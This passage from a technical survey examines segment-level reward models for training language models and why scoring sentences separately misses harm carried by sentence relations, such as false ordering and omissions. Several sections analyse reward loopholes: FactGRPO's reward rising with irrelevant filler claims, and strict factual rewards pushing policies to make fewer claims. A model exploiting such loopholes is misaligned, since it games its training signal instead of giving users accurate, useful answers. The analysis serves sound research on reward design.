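| Short standalone facts, one at a time | 50.45 |
| Sentences, using the model AlignScore | 56.63 |
| Whole summary, best language-model judge | 64.23 |

Checking facts separately did no better than chance, as expected when every fact is true. AlignScore did slightly better, perhaps because a single sentence can mention two events and their order.

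The best judge of the whole text also did poorly. It still ranked the deceptive summary higher in more than a third of pairs, if ties are ignored. These results therefore show that scoring separate facts can't detect false ordering, but they give only weak support to whole-response scoring. The judges also had the source to compare with the summary, whereas a reward model often has only the user's prompt and the response. (The developers of MontageLie also built DoveScore, which adds a check on the order of events.)

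*FACTWASH* (2026) tests newer judges on a related problem, in which the notes that an AI system saves for later use can turn hearsay into fact. For example, "A neighbour thinks the tablets caused the rash" might become "The tablets caused the rash", which loses an Attribution relation in RST terms. A human labeller flagged 20 such notes in a system's real output as likely to mislead a later reader. Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same instructions, missed 14 of the 20, though almost everything it flagged was misleading. The more capable Claude Sonnet 5 agreed more closely with the labeller, but not fully.

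The judge's explanations suggest that it missed them because it checked whether the "core fact" had survived, but not whether the doubt about it had. It did much better on notes with obvious signs of hearsay, such as "rumor has it". *FACTWASH* tested only two models with one set of instructions, and a different prompt might help. But checking only for core facts would also explain poor results on reordered stories, where every core fact survives.

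### Scoring a segment after reading what came before

The main reply to the argument against small units is that a reward model doesn't have to score them in isolation. It can read the prompt $x$ and all the earlier segments before it scores segment $e_i$:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i u(e_i \mid x, e_1, \ldots, e_{i-1})$$

With this kind of score, the advice about wine can get 0 if the response hasn't mentioned driving and −1 if it has, so the total is correct in all four cases. The formula is still a sum, but the additive-fit calculation doesn't apply because each term can depend on earlier segments. Any score for a whole response can be divided up this way, as it is in RED.

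This is a strong reply, because most of the segment-level reward models covered so far do read the earlier text. But a model that can represent the relation may not have learned it. If annotators label each segment without seeing the others, their labels can't teach the model to penalize the combination. The whole-text judges in MontageLie were given the full story and still often missed the false order.

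Reading more text can also make a model worse at finding harm within a single sentence. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, first asked language models about sentences one at a time. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.

| Type of sentence | Actually harmful (%) | Flagged (%) | Share of harmful sentences found (%) | Share of flagged sentences that were harmful (%) |
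|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 10.8 | 37.5 | 98.4 | 28.4 |
| Offensive | 33.2 | 68.6 | 89.4 | 43.3 |
| Hate speech | 38.1 | 71.1 | 89.1 | 47.8 |

When Ghorbanpour and Fraser asked models to judge sentences one at a time, the models missed few harmful sentences but flagged many harmless ones. They then mixed the sentences into numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens and asked the models for the numbers of the harmful ones. The proportion of sentences that LLaMA-3 flagged moved closer to the proportion that were harmful, but it found fewer of the harmful sentences, and fewer still as the lists grew. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a longer text gives a model a better idea of how many sentences are harmful without helping it tell which ones are.

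The models were generally better at finding harmful sentences near the beginning of a list. If reward models behave the same way, they may miss relation-only harm, because penalizing it depends on recognizing the later segment.

However, the sentences came from random posts and were unrelated. The experiment measures how well models find harmful sentences among many others, and it can't show whether context helps them understand a relation between sentences. The task also changed from answering yes or no to listing numbers. A reward model that read the earlier text but scored one segment at a time would match neither set-up.

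### When earlier text is not enough

Many fact-checking methods rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself, then check the claims separately. This can help with pronouns. "They should be thrown out today" becomes "The two ill tenants should be thrown out today", and the harm now lies within one unit. But rewriting can also remove order and connectives. Versions A and B of Mara's story both become the same two facts:

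- Mara stopped taking the tablets on Wednesday.
- Mara's rash was gone by Friday.

A model that scores each fact in isolation must give both versions the same total score. Giving it the facts in order wouldn't fully solve this, because "so" would still be missing. Losing "but", "provided that" or "according to a neighbour" causes a similar problem. The reward model would need either the original text or a record of how the facts are related.

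If a response quotes bad advice and then condemns it, a reward model that reads only the text so far might penalize the quotation before reaching the rebuttal. Scoring each segment by how much it changes the total score can correct this. The total might drop by 1 at the quotation and rise by 1 at the rebuttal, so in PPO without discounting, the quotation's tokens would get a return of −1 + 1 = 0. A model that scored each segment directly would have to give the rebuttal an explicit bonus or read the later text before scoring the quotation, as the question-answering models of Wu and colleagues do.

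An omission is harder to detect, because no later segment reveals the problem. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that received three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It answered that the passages did not give enough information to determine the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

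Kumar and colleagues compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, and access to the source mattered more than the choice of judge. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty text a judge flags and the share of sound text it passes, where 0.5 is chance. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

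Given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judges still found 98% of the errors that they found with the full text. But on news summaries, also giving them a correct reference summary along with the article removed 82% of the precision they had gained from the article.

In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using reports from a judge that could not see the task's instructions. The share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without a report raised it to 87%. This judge saw less than a normal reward model, which has the user's request. But in a smaller follow-up, a judge that saw the request but not the detailed requirements did nearly as much damage. Revision is different from training, but a reward model missing the same information could push a policy in the same wrong direction.

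Judges from 2026 also rarely flag text that misleads by omission when given only that text. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 294 passages from company reports connected to accounting cases brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A passage might attribute a rise in revenue to strong customer demand and omit that the company had recorded sales too early. GPT-5.5 flagged 4% of the passages as misleading and DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged 6%. The best result was 25%, from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons before it answers.

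Every passage in this set was misleading, so a judge that always answered "misleading" would have scored 100%, and the test can't show whether a judge can tell honest reports from dishonest ones. Many of the passages may not have contained enough information on their own to justify suspicion. In another task, Liu and colleagues gave the same models both the original and the corrected accounts, along with management's explanation, and the models called at least 33 of 34 explanations misleading. All 34 were misleading, so this result has the same weakness, and a corrected set of accounts is itself a strong hint. Still, the difference between the two tasks is consistent with what Kumar and colleagues found about access to the source.

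### Writing out what the reader would infer

If the harm lies in an unstated conclusion, one remedy is to state that conclusion and check it. Tang and colleagues' system, TRACER, does this for claims that an ordinary fact-checker has already assessed. With Mara's story it might work as follows:

1. It separates the available evidence into facts that the text presents and facts that it leaves out. The fading since Monday is left out.
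2. It writes down the implied message, that the tablets caused the rash.
3. It lists assumptions behind that message, such as that the rash was not already clearing up.
4. It asks whether the message would still hold if an assumption were false. If not, it looks for omitted evidence that bears on that assumption, and finds the fading since Monday.
5. It reconsiders the verdict, and could change it from "true" to "half-true".

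Tang and colleagues tested TRACER on 2,000 political claims, of which 406 were half-true. They added it to two methods that prompt a language model to check claims step by step. The table shows scores for the half-true label only.

| Method | Recall on half-truths (%) | Precision (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 63.8 | 45.0 | 52.8 |
| The same with TRACER | 79.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 |
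| HiSS | 37.9 | 53.7 | 44.4 |
| The same with TRACER | 66.8 | 55.3 | 60.5 |

TRACER found many more half-truths without lowering precision, but about half of the claims that the systems called half-true had a different label. A reward model with that error rate would often penalize claims for the wrong reason. The evidence also came from articles by the fact-checking organization PolitiFact, so a journalist had already found most of the missing facts. A reward model scoring a new response would have to find them itself.

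Other systems try to recover the missing facts without a finished fact-check. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes one that compares a news article with related coverage, writes the missing fact as a sentence, and uses that sentence when it judges the article. The system can then treat the omission as a relation between two pieces of text, but only if the related coverage contains the fact.

Counting omissions would not work, since every text leaves something out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news into eight types, such as missing background, comparisons and consequences. Misleading articles were less likely than others to leave out who was responsible or to play down a risk, apparently because blame and alarm are central to many false stories. Penalizing all omissions could therefore penalize the wrong articles, and it would also push a policy toward longer answers.

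Chan and colleagues propose a broader version of the idea, called claim expansion. A language model lists the conclusions readers would probably draw from a text, and a fact-checker tests each one. The text's score depends on the share of these conclusions that the evidence supports. For version B, the list would include "The tablets caused the rash", a single false claim that even a model scoring isolated sentences could penalize. The same method could cover false causes, lost conditions and half-truths, but Chan and colleagues report no experiments.

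They also warn against requiring every conclusion to follow strictly from the evidence. Readers told that a central bank might raise interest rates reasonably conclude that it also might not, although this doesn't follow in formal logic. A checker that rejected such conclusions would penalize ordinary, honest sentences. The language model might also list conclusions that no real reader would draw, and the policy would then lose reward for something it had neither stated nor implied.

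## Combining unit scores and adding a score for relations

Claim expansion would turn each implied conclusion into one more unit to check. Training the policy then requires combining the unit scores into one overall score. The rule for combining them determines whether adding a sentence raises or lowers the policy's reward, and none of the simple rules includes a term for how two units relate.

### Sum, mean, minimum and learned weights

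A developer can combine a response's unit scores $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ by adding them up, averaging them, taking the lowest, or computing a weighted average, $\sum_i w_i u_i$, with weights that add up to 1 and depend on the text. The sentence-level reward model of Qiu and colleagues learns such weights. For clauses, a developer could base the weights on nuclearity.

In the invented cases below, a useful unit scores 1, a filler unit (true but irrelevant) scores 0.2, and a dangerous unit scores −1. The last column assumes a model that gives useful units a relative weight of 1, filler units 0.1, and dangerous units 3.

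| Response | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five useful units | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five useful units and five filler units | 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.93 |
| One useful unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five useful units and one dangerous unit | 4 | 0.67 | −1 | 0.25 |

Adding the filler raises the sum from 5 to 6 but lowers the mean from 1 to 0.6. Whether the sum rewards padding depends on which units score above zero. If the developer subtracted 0.5 from every score, each filler unit would score −0.3, and adding the filler would lower the sum from 2.5 to 1. Yin and colleagues' normalization has a similar effect because it moves a typical segment's score to about zero.

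The mean removes the incentive to pad but gives one useful sentence the same score as five. It also dilutes harm, since a response with 99 useful units and one dangerous unit still has a mean of 0.98.

If a response is scored by its lowest-scoring unit, a dangerous unit lowers the score however long the response is, but the response gets no credit for saying more. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a strict version of this method for long answers. The factual score is 1 if the reference material supports every claim and 0 otherwise. The reward is this score minus penalties for format and information density.

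Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported. An answer with 20 claims then has every claim supported, and so scores 1, about 36% of the time. An answer with 40 claims does so only 13% of the time, so the easiest way for the policy to increase its reward is to make fewer claims. In GRPO with eight 40-claim responses per prompt, all eight would score 0 on about a third of prompts, and the policy would learn nothing from the factual score on those prompts.

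Learned weights look best in the table because the example assumes good ones. A real reward model has to learn them from preferences, and if few training responses contain dangerous advice, it may never learn to weight that advice heavily.

### What policies learn from averages

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with several mixtures of factual rewards. One reward was the mean truthfulness of the response's claims, as estimated by a small reward model. Two others used a checklist of facts that the model could state before training and that Wikipedia supported. The first measured how many checklist facts the response covered, and the second measured how often the response was correct about the ones it attempted.

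The table shows three of the mixtures. Precision is the share of claims that outside evidence supports, and recall measures the number of supported claims against a target of 32. The win rates come from two other sets of prompts, LongFact and Factory.

| Factual reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate, LongFact (%) | Win rate, Factory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.435 | 0.661 | – | – |
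| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0 | 81.5 |
| Mean truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8 | 15.3 |
| Half truthfulness, half checklist | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6 | 65.5 |

Training on the mean alone made the answers much more accurate and much less informative, as expected from the arithmetic. The mixed reward improved accuracy without reducing coverage. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) found the same trade-off across several kinds of reward. Strict penalties for unsupported claims reduced coverage, and rewards for covering a list of key points made the answers' claims less well supported.

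Developers often try to prevent short answers by adding a bonus for detail. FactGRPO, a method for training models to write factual long answers, uses

$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda_{\text{len}}\log(1+S) + \lambda_{\text{llm}}\,J$$

where $T$ is the number of claims, $S$ is the number that evidence supports, and $J$ is a language model's rating of relevance. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses a closely related reward as a baseline, explains that the detail and relevance terms are there to avoid overly short responses.

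The first term already favours length slightly. Five supported claims score 5/6, or 0.83. Adding five true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 10/11, or 0.91, even with $\lambda_{\text{len}}$ set to zero, as it is in the released version.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained FactGRPO and four other methods and found this loophole in practice. FactGRPO's average reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography, even with the relevance term, which was too weak to offset the rest of the reward. The FactGRPO model included filler in 36% of its biographies.

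That percentage doesn't show that the reward increased filler. Among the methods that answered at length, between 178 and 223 of 490 biographies contained filler, and 36% is at the bottom of that range. The FactGRPO model also made slightly fewer claims per biography than the untrained model (25.4 against 27.6). Amatya and colleagues trained it for only a tenth of the published number of steps, and its reward stayed flat. The experiment therefore shows that filler raises the reward, but not that training on the reward produces more filler.

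The labels for filler are also uncertain. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the automatic relevance filter was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so some claims labeled as filler were relevant.

### FORK: scoring whether each unit is needed

Rubric rewards have the opposite weakness to a mean of claims. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain, and the usual reward is the weighted share of items that the answer covers. An irrelevant or false sentence costs nothing unless an item forbids it. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, treat this coverage as recall and combine it with a precision score. Their reward, FORK, takes four steps:

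1. A language model divides the response into units of about one sentence. It replaces pronouns where a unit would otherwise be unclear, and discards greetings, headings, transitions and discourse markers such as "first" and "in summary".
2. It matches units to rubric items. Each item has one point of credit, which the matching units share equally.
3. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the model sets for that response. The model also marks each unit as factually correct or not.
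4. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines it with recall:

$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{Prec}\cdot\text{Rec}}{\beta^2\,\text{Prec}+\text{Rec}}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the F1 formula used for segmentation agreement. A higher $\beta$ gives recall more weight.

Suppose the rubric for Mara's question has two items: advising her to keep taking the tablets and naming the warning signs of an allergy. An answer gives the advice three times, lists the warning signs once and adds a sentence about the tablets' packaging. Each copy of the advice gets a third of a point, the list of warning signs gets one point and the sentence about packaging gets zero.

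With a threshold of 0.3, four of the five units count as necessary. If all four are correct, precision is 0.8 and the reward is 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, none of the three copies of the advice counts as necessary, not even the one Mara needed, and the reward drops to 0.33. At either threshold, a two-sentence answer with one copy of the advice would earn a reward of 1, so the reward favors cutting the repetition.

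The next table shows results on medical questions for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-5.4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before training.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate (%) | Length relative to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 1.0 |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Rubric coverage with new items added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 3.6 |
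| One preference judgement of the whole response | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 1.5 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 1.5 |

The paper's abstract reports that FORK won 68.0% of comparisons, while the best coverage reward won 10.6%. Plain rubric coverage won only 3.1% because its answers were long and contained too much that was unnecessary or wrong.

Judging the whole response, without dividing it into units, gave a win rate only 2.6 points below FORK's, a gap small enough to be chance on 1,391 questions. This method had an advantage because its training reward compared responses with the untrained model's answers, which is nearly what the win rate measures. FORK's benefit was clearer in recall, which was five points higher.

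Averaging precision and recall instead of using F1 gave slightly higher precision (55.3) but cut recall to 26.2. A response with perfect precision and a recall of 0.2 averages 0.6, the same as a response with 0.6 on both, but its F1 is only 0.33.

Ryu and colleagues also compared sentence-like units with units cut at line breaks, using a simpler version of the reward in which a language model judges necessity directly, without sharing out credit. The model trained with sentence-like units won 44.0% of comparisons against the untrained model, and the one trained with line-break units won 37.8%, though recall was slightly higher with line breaks (35.7 against 33.8). Both win rates were far above the 3.1% for plain coverage, so adding a precision term raised the win rate much more than changing the unit boundaries did.

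FORK's formula doesn't score relations, so version B of Mara's story would count as two correct units. Discarding discourse markers could also remove a word that distinguishes an accurate account from a misleading one, if the model treats "however" or "so" as only organizational.

### A term for each pair of units

The most direct repair adds a score for every pair:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u(e_i) + \lambda \sum_{i<j} s(e_i, e_j)$$

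With $\lambda = 1$ and a score of −1 for the pair, this gives the right total for every combination of the advice about driving and wine.

The cost grows with the square of the number of units, because $n$ units have $n(n-1)/2$ pairs.

| Units | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 45 |
| 50 | 1,225 |
| 100 | 4,950 |

Ryu and colleagues sampled 16 responses for each of the 128 prompts in a batch. If each response had 50 units, scoring every pair of units within a response would take about 2.5 million judgements per batch. Scoring only neighbouring units would take 49 judgements per response, but it would miss how a unit relates to a condition stated three paragraphs earlier. Scoring only the joins in a discourse tree would also take 49, but the reward would depend on a parser's unreliable relation labels.

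The more pairs a judge scores, the more false penalties it gives. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless pairs, a harmless response with 50 units, which form 1,225 pairs, gets about 12 false penalties, and the policy could avoid most of them by writing less. Averaging over the pairs would fix that, but a single dangerous pair would then lower the average by only 1/1,225.

Some harms appear only when three units are combined. Suppose Mara may take at most two tablets a day, and an assistant tells her to take one in the morning, one at lunch and one at night. Any two of these instructions are safe together, so a correct pairwise term scores each pair 0 and does not penalize the overdose. A penalty of 1/3 on each pair would add up to −1 for the full set, but it would also penalize safe advice to take two tablets.

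A third unit can also make a harmful pair harmless. The passage "Mara stopped taking the tablets on Wednesday. Her rash had been fading since Monday. It was gone by Friday." contains the same two events as version B, but the middle sentence prevents the false inference. A scorer that examined only the first and last sentences would penalize an honest account. Giving it the full text would help, but would make the input for every pair much longer.

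None of the reward models covered here adds a score for relations between units. *S2T-RLHF* comes closest with its sentence-by-sentence matrix, but it uses the matrix only to divide a fixed reward among sentences, so the matrix can't lower the total for a harmful pair.

### Checking the order of events

DoveScore scores one kind of relation, the order of events in time. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces it alongside MontageLie, the benchmark of true events rearranged into false stories. A language model divides a summary into events and descriptive facts, such as "octopuses have three hearts", and checks each one against the source. It then lists the correct events twice, once in the source's order and once in the summary's.

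The order score $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the share of event pairs that the summary reverses. The total is

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

where $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptive facts that are correct, and $\alpha$ is the proportion of all the facts that are events. Because the event score is multiplied by the order score, a summary made up of true events in the wrong order still loses points.

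Suppose a summary reads, "Mara stopped taking the tablets. Her rash began to fade. By Friday it was gone." The rash actually began to fade before she stopped taking the tablets, so the summary reverses one of the three pairs of events. $S_{EO}$ and the DoveScore are both 2/3, whereas checking the facts one at a time would give a score of 1.

The table compares average AUC on MontageLie at each difficulty level. An AUC of 50 is chance. All three methods use GPT-4o-mini. Harder stories reverse fewer pairs of events.

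| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate facts | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| Judgement of the whole summary | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

The order check raised the average by almost 15 points over separate facts, which is good evidence that the relation carries information the facts lack. But DoveScore beat a simple judgement of the whole summary by only one point, and it lost at the hardest level. The formula helps explain these results, because it counts reversals without weighing what they imply. A story with ten events has 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events lowers the order score by just 0.02, even if the swap makes a victim look like the aggressor.

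It would also miss the false cause in versions A and B of Mara's story, because both give the events in the right order. It would miss lost conditions and omissions too. A developer could replace $S_{EO}$ with the share of all stated or implied relations that the evidence supports, but would first need a way to identify those relations.

DoveScore would take fairly little computation to use as a reward, because the number of fact checks grows in proportion to the number of facts and one call sorts the whole list. Zheng and colleagues chose a single sort over comparing events two at a time to save computation, and they say the sorting step most needs work. But the method needs a source text with a known order of events, which many requests to an assistant don't supply.

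### Keeping a whole-response score beside the unit scores

A developer could avoid naming relations altogether and let a reward model judge the full text:

$$R(x,y) = \eta\,W(x,y) + (1-\eta)\,C(u_1,\ldots,u_n)$$

Here $W$ is the whole-response score, $C$ is any rule for combining unit scores, and $\eta$ sets the balance. Adding $W$ requires one extra evaluation per response and can cover every kind of relation-only harm, including the three tablets, if $W$ reflects the harm and has enough weight.

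The weight is a problem. Li and colleagues' total reward combined their factual scores, a length penalty and an ordinary preference model's score multiplied by 0.1. The preference score was still included when they used mean truthfulness as the only factual score, but it did not prevent the collapse in recall or the 15.3% win rate on Factory.

A small $W$ would be just as easy to outweigh when an answer is harmful. In their best mixture, checklist coverage had a weight of 1/4, so covering one more item out of ten added 0.025 to the score. A misleading answer that covered one extra item would get the higher total unless the preference model scored it more than 0.25 lower.

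Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, combine the two levels at each token instead of in the total. A language model extracts facts from the policy's reasoning and records which tokens each fact came from. A verifier rates how well the evidence supports the fact, giving a score $r$ between −1 and 1. It then rates the fact again without the most relevant sentence of evidence. If the rating hardly moves, the verifier was probably not relying on the evidence, and the fact gets a low reliability weight $w$. The advantage for the fact's tokens is

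$$\bar A = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

where $A$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole response.

Suppose a good response with $A = 1$ contains a false claim with $r = -0.8$. If removing the evidence changes the rating by 0.5, FARCA's settings give $w \approx 0.85$, and the claim's tokens get an advantage of −0.52. If removing it changes the rating by only 0.02, $w$ is about 0.33 and the tokens get 0.40. Unlike ABC and DATC, FARCA can suppress a false clause inside a good response when the verdict seems reliable.

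On four hallucination tests, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 25.4 when trained with FARCA and 23.2 when trained with ordinary GRPO on the same data. Spreading each fact's credit over its whole sentence lowered the average to 24.4, and so did treating every verdict as reliable, so both parts of the method seem to help a little. FARCA also raised the score on a mathematics test from 53.2 to 63.2, but the mathematical training problems used standard GRPO, so factual credit may not be the only difference between the two runs.

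When harm comes only from the relation between sentences, the same formula could undo the benefit of a whole-response score. Suppose a reward model correctly penalizes version B of Mara's story, so that $A = -1$. Both sentences are true, and the verifier gives each an $r$ of 0.9 with a weight of 0.85. Their tokens then get an advantage of about +0.61, so training reinforces both sentences even though they mislead together. To keep the penalty, a developer would have to stop true facts from reversing it, but this would also remove FARCA's protection for true facts in responses that are bad for other reasons.

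### Sharing the blame for a harmful pair

When a reward model penalizes a combination, the training algorithm still has to divide the penalty among its parts. Suppose the driving sentence is followed by the wine sentence, and the pair scores −1 while anything less scores 0. Scoring the sentences separately gives 0 and 0. Taking the differences between successive prefixes, as in RED, gives 0 and −1, so the second sentence receives the whole penalty. If the wine sentence came first, the driving sentence would receive it.

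Shapley values remove this dependence on order. A unit's Shapley value is the average change it makes when units join the text one at a time, over every possible order of joining:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ units, and $v(S)$ is the score of a text containing only the units in $S$. The driving sentence changes the score by 0 if it joins first and by −1 if it joins second, so its value is the average, −0.5, and the wine sentence gets the same. In the example of the three tablets, each instruction would get −1/3.

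*SAVOIR* (2026), which applies the method to whole utterances in dialogue, lists four properties of the resulting values. The values add up to the total score minus the score of an empty text. Units that contribute equally get equal values, and a unit that never changes the score gets 0. If two scoring systems are added together, each unit's value is the sum of its values under the two systems.

*SCAR* uses Shapley values as rewards in PPO. The units can be tokens, phrases from a grammatical parse, or sentences. To find $v(S)$, it blanks out the units outside $S$ and runs the ordinary reward model on the resulting text. It then places each unit's Shapley value on that unit's last token. A setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the reward it distributes this way, and the rest stays at the end of the response.

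Computing exact values for $n$ units requires scoring every subset of them, or $2^n$ texts. That is 1,024 texts for ten units and over a million for twenty. SCAR therefore groups units into a hierarchy and, when valuing a unit, usually includes or omits each of the other groups as a whole. This approximation, called the Owen value, reduces the number of texts to roughly $n^2$.

The table gives the average reward-model score after training, over five runs.

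| Task | Reward at the end only | Even division | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

AI judges preferred SCAR's summaries to those from standard training 61.2% of the time, and its answers to instructions 56.3% of the time. Scoring single tokens made SCAR so slow that ABC gained more reward per hour of computing on the summaries. SCAR gained the most when it scored phrases instead. Chen and colleagues object that the credits depend closely on the reward model's scores and can be sensitive to noise in them.

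Splitting blame equally can give the wrong training signal. SCAR proves that the best policy stays the same, but the proof relies on each response keeping its total reward. PPO credits a token only with rewards at or after its own position. Since the Shapley value of an earlier sentence can depend on what the policy writes later, PPO can leave out part of a later sentence's effect on the total reward.

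Suppose the user asked about wine, so the wine sentence is worth 0.7 alone, and the pair still carries a penalty of 1. Adding the wine sentence after the driving sentence lowers the total from 0 to −0.3, so the policy should leave it out. The Shapley values are −0.5 for driving and +0.2 for wine, so PPO could learn to add the wine sentence. Prefix differences would give it −0.3, the true effect of adding it. Keeping more than 40% of the reward at the end of the response would also make the wine sentence's credit negative here.

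Another difficulty with blanking out units is that the reward model has to score incomplete texts. If an assistant quotes bad advice and then condemns it, one of SCAR's partial texts contains only the quotation. If the reward model gives that text −1 and the others 0, the quotation gets −0.5 and the condemnation +0.5, although the full response deserves no penalty.

*Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard preference models can't score partial texts properly. It applies the idea to product search instead, where a fragment such as "blue midi dress" is a valid query that a search engine can score. The method tests only runs of neighbouring segments up to a maximum length, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of segments. It reached the same search quality as GRPO in about half as many training steps. But if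 the driving and wine sentences were too far apart to fit in one run, the method would not detect the harm they cause together.
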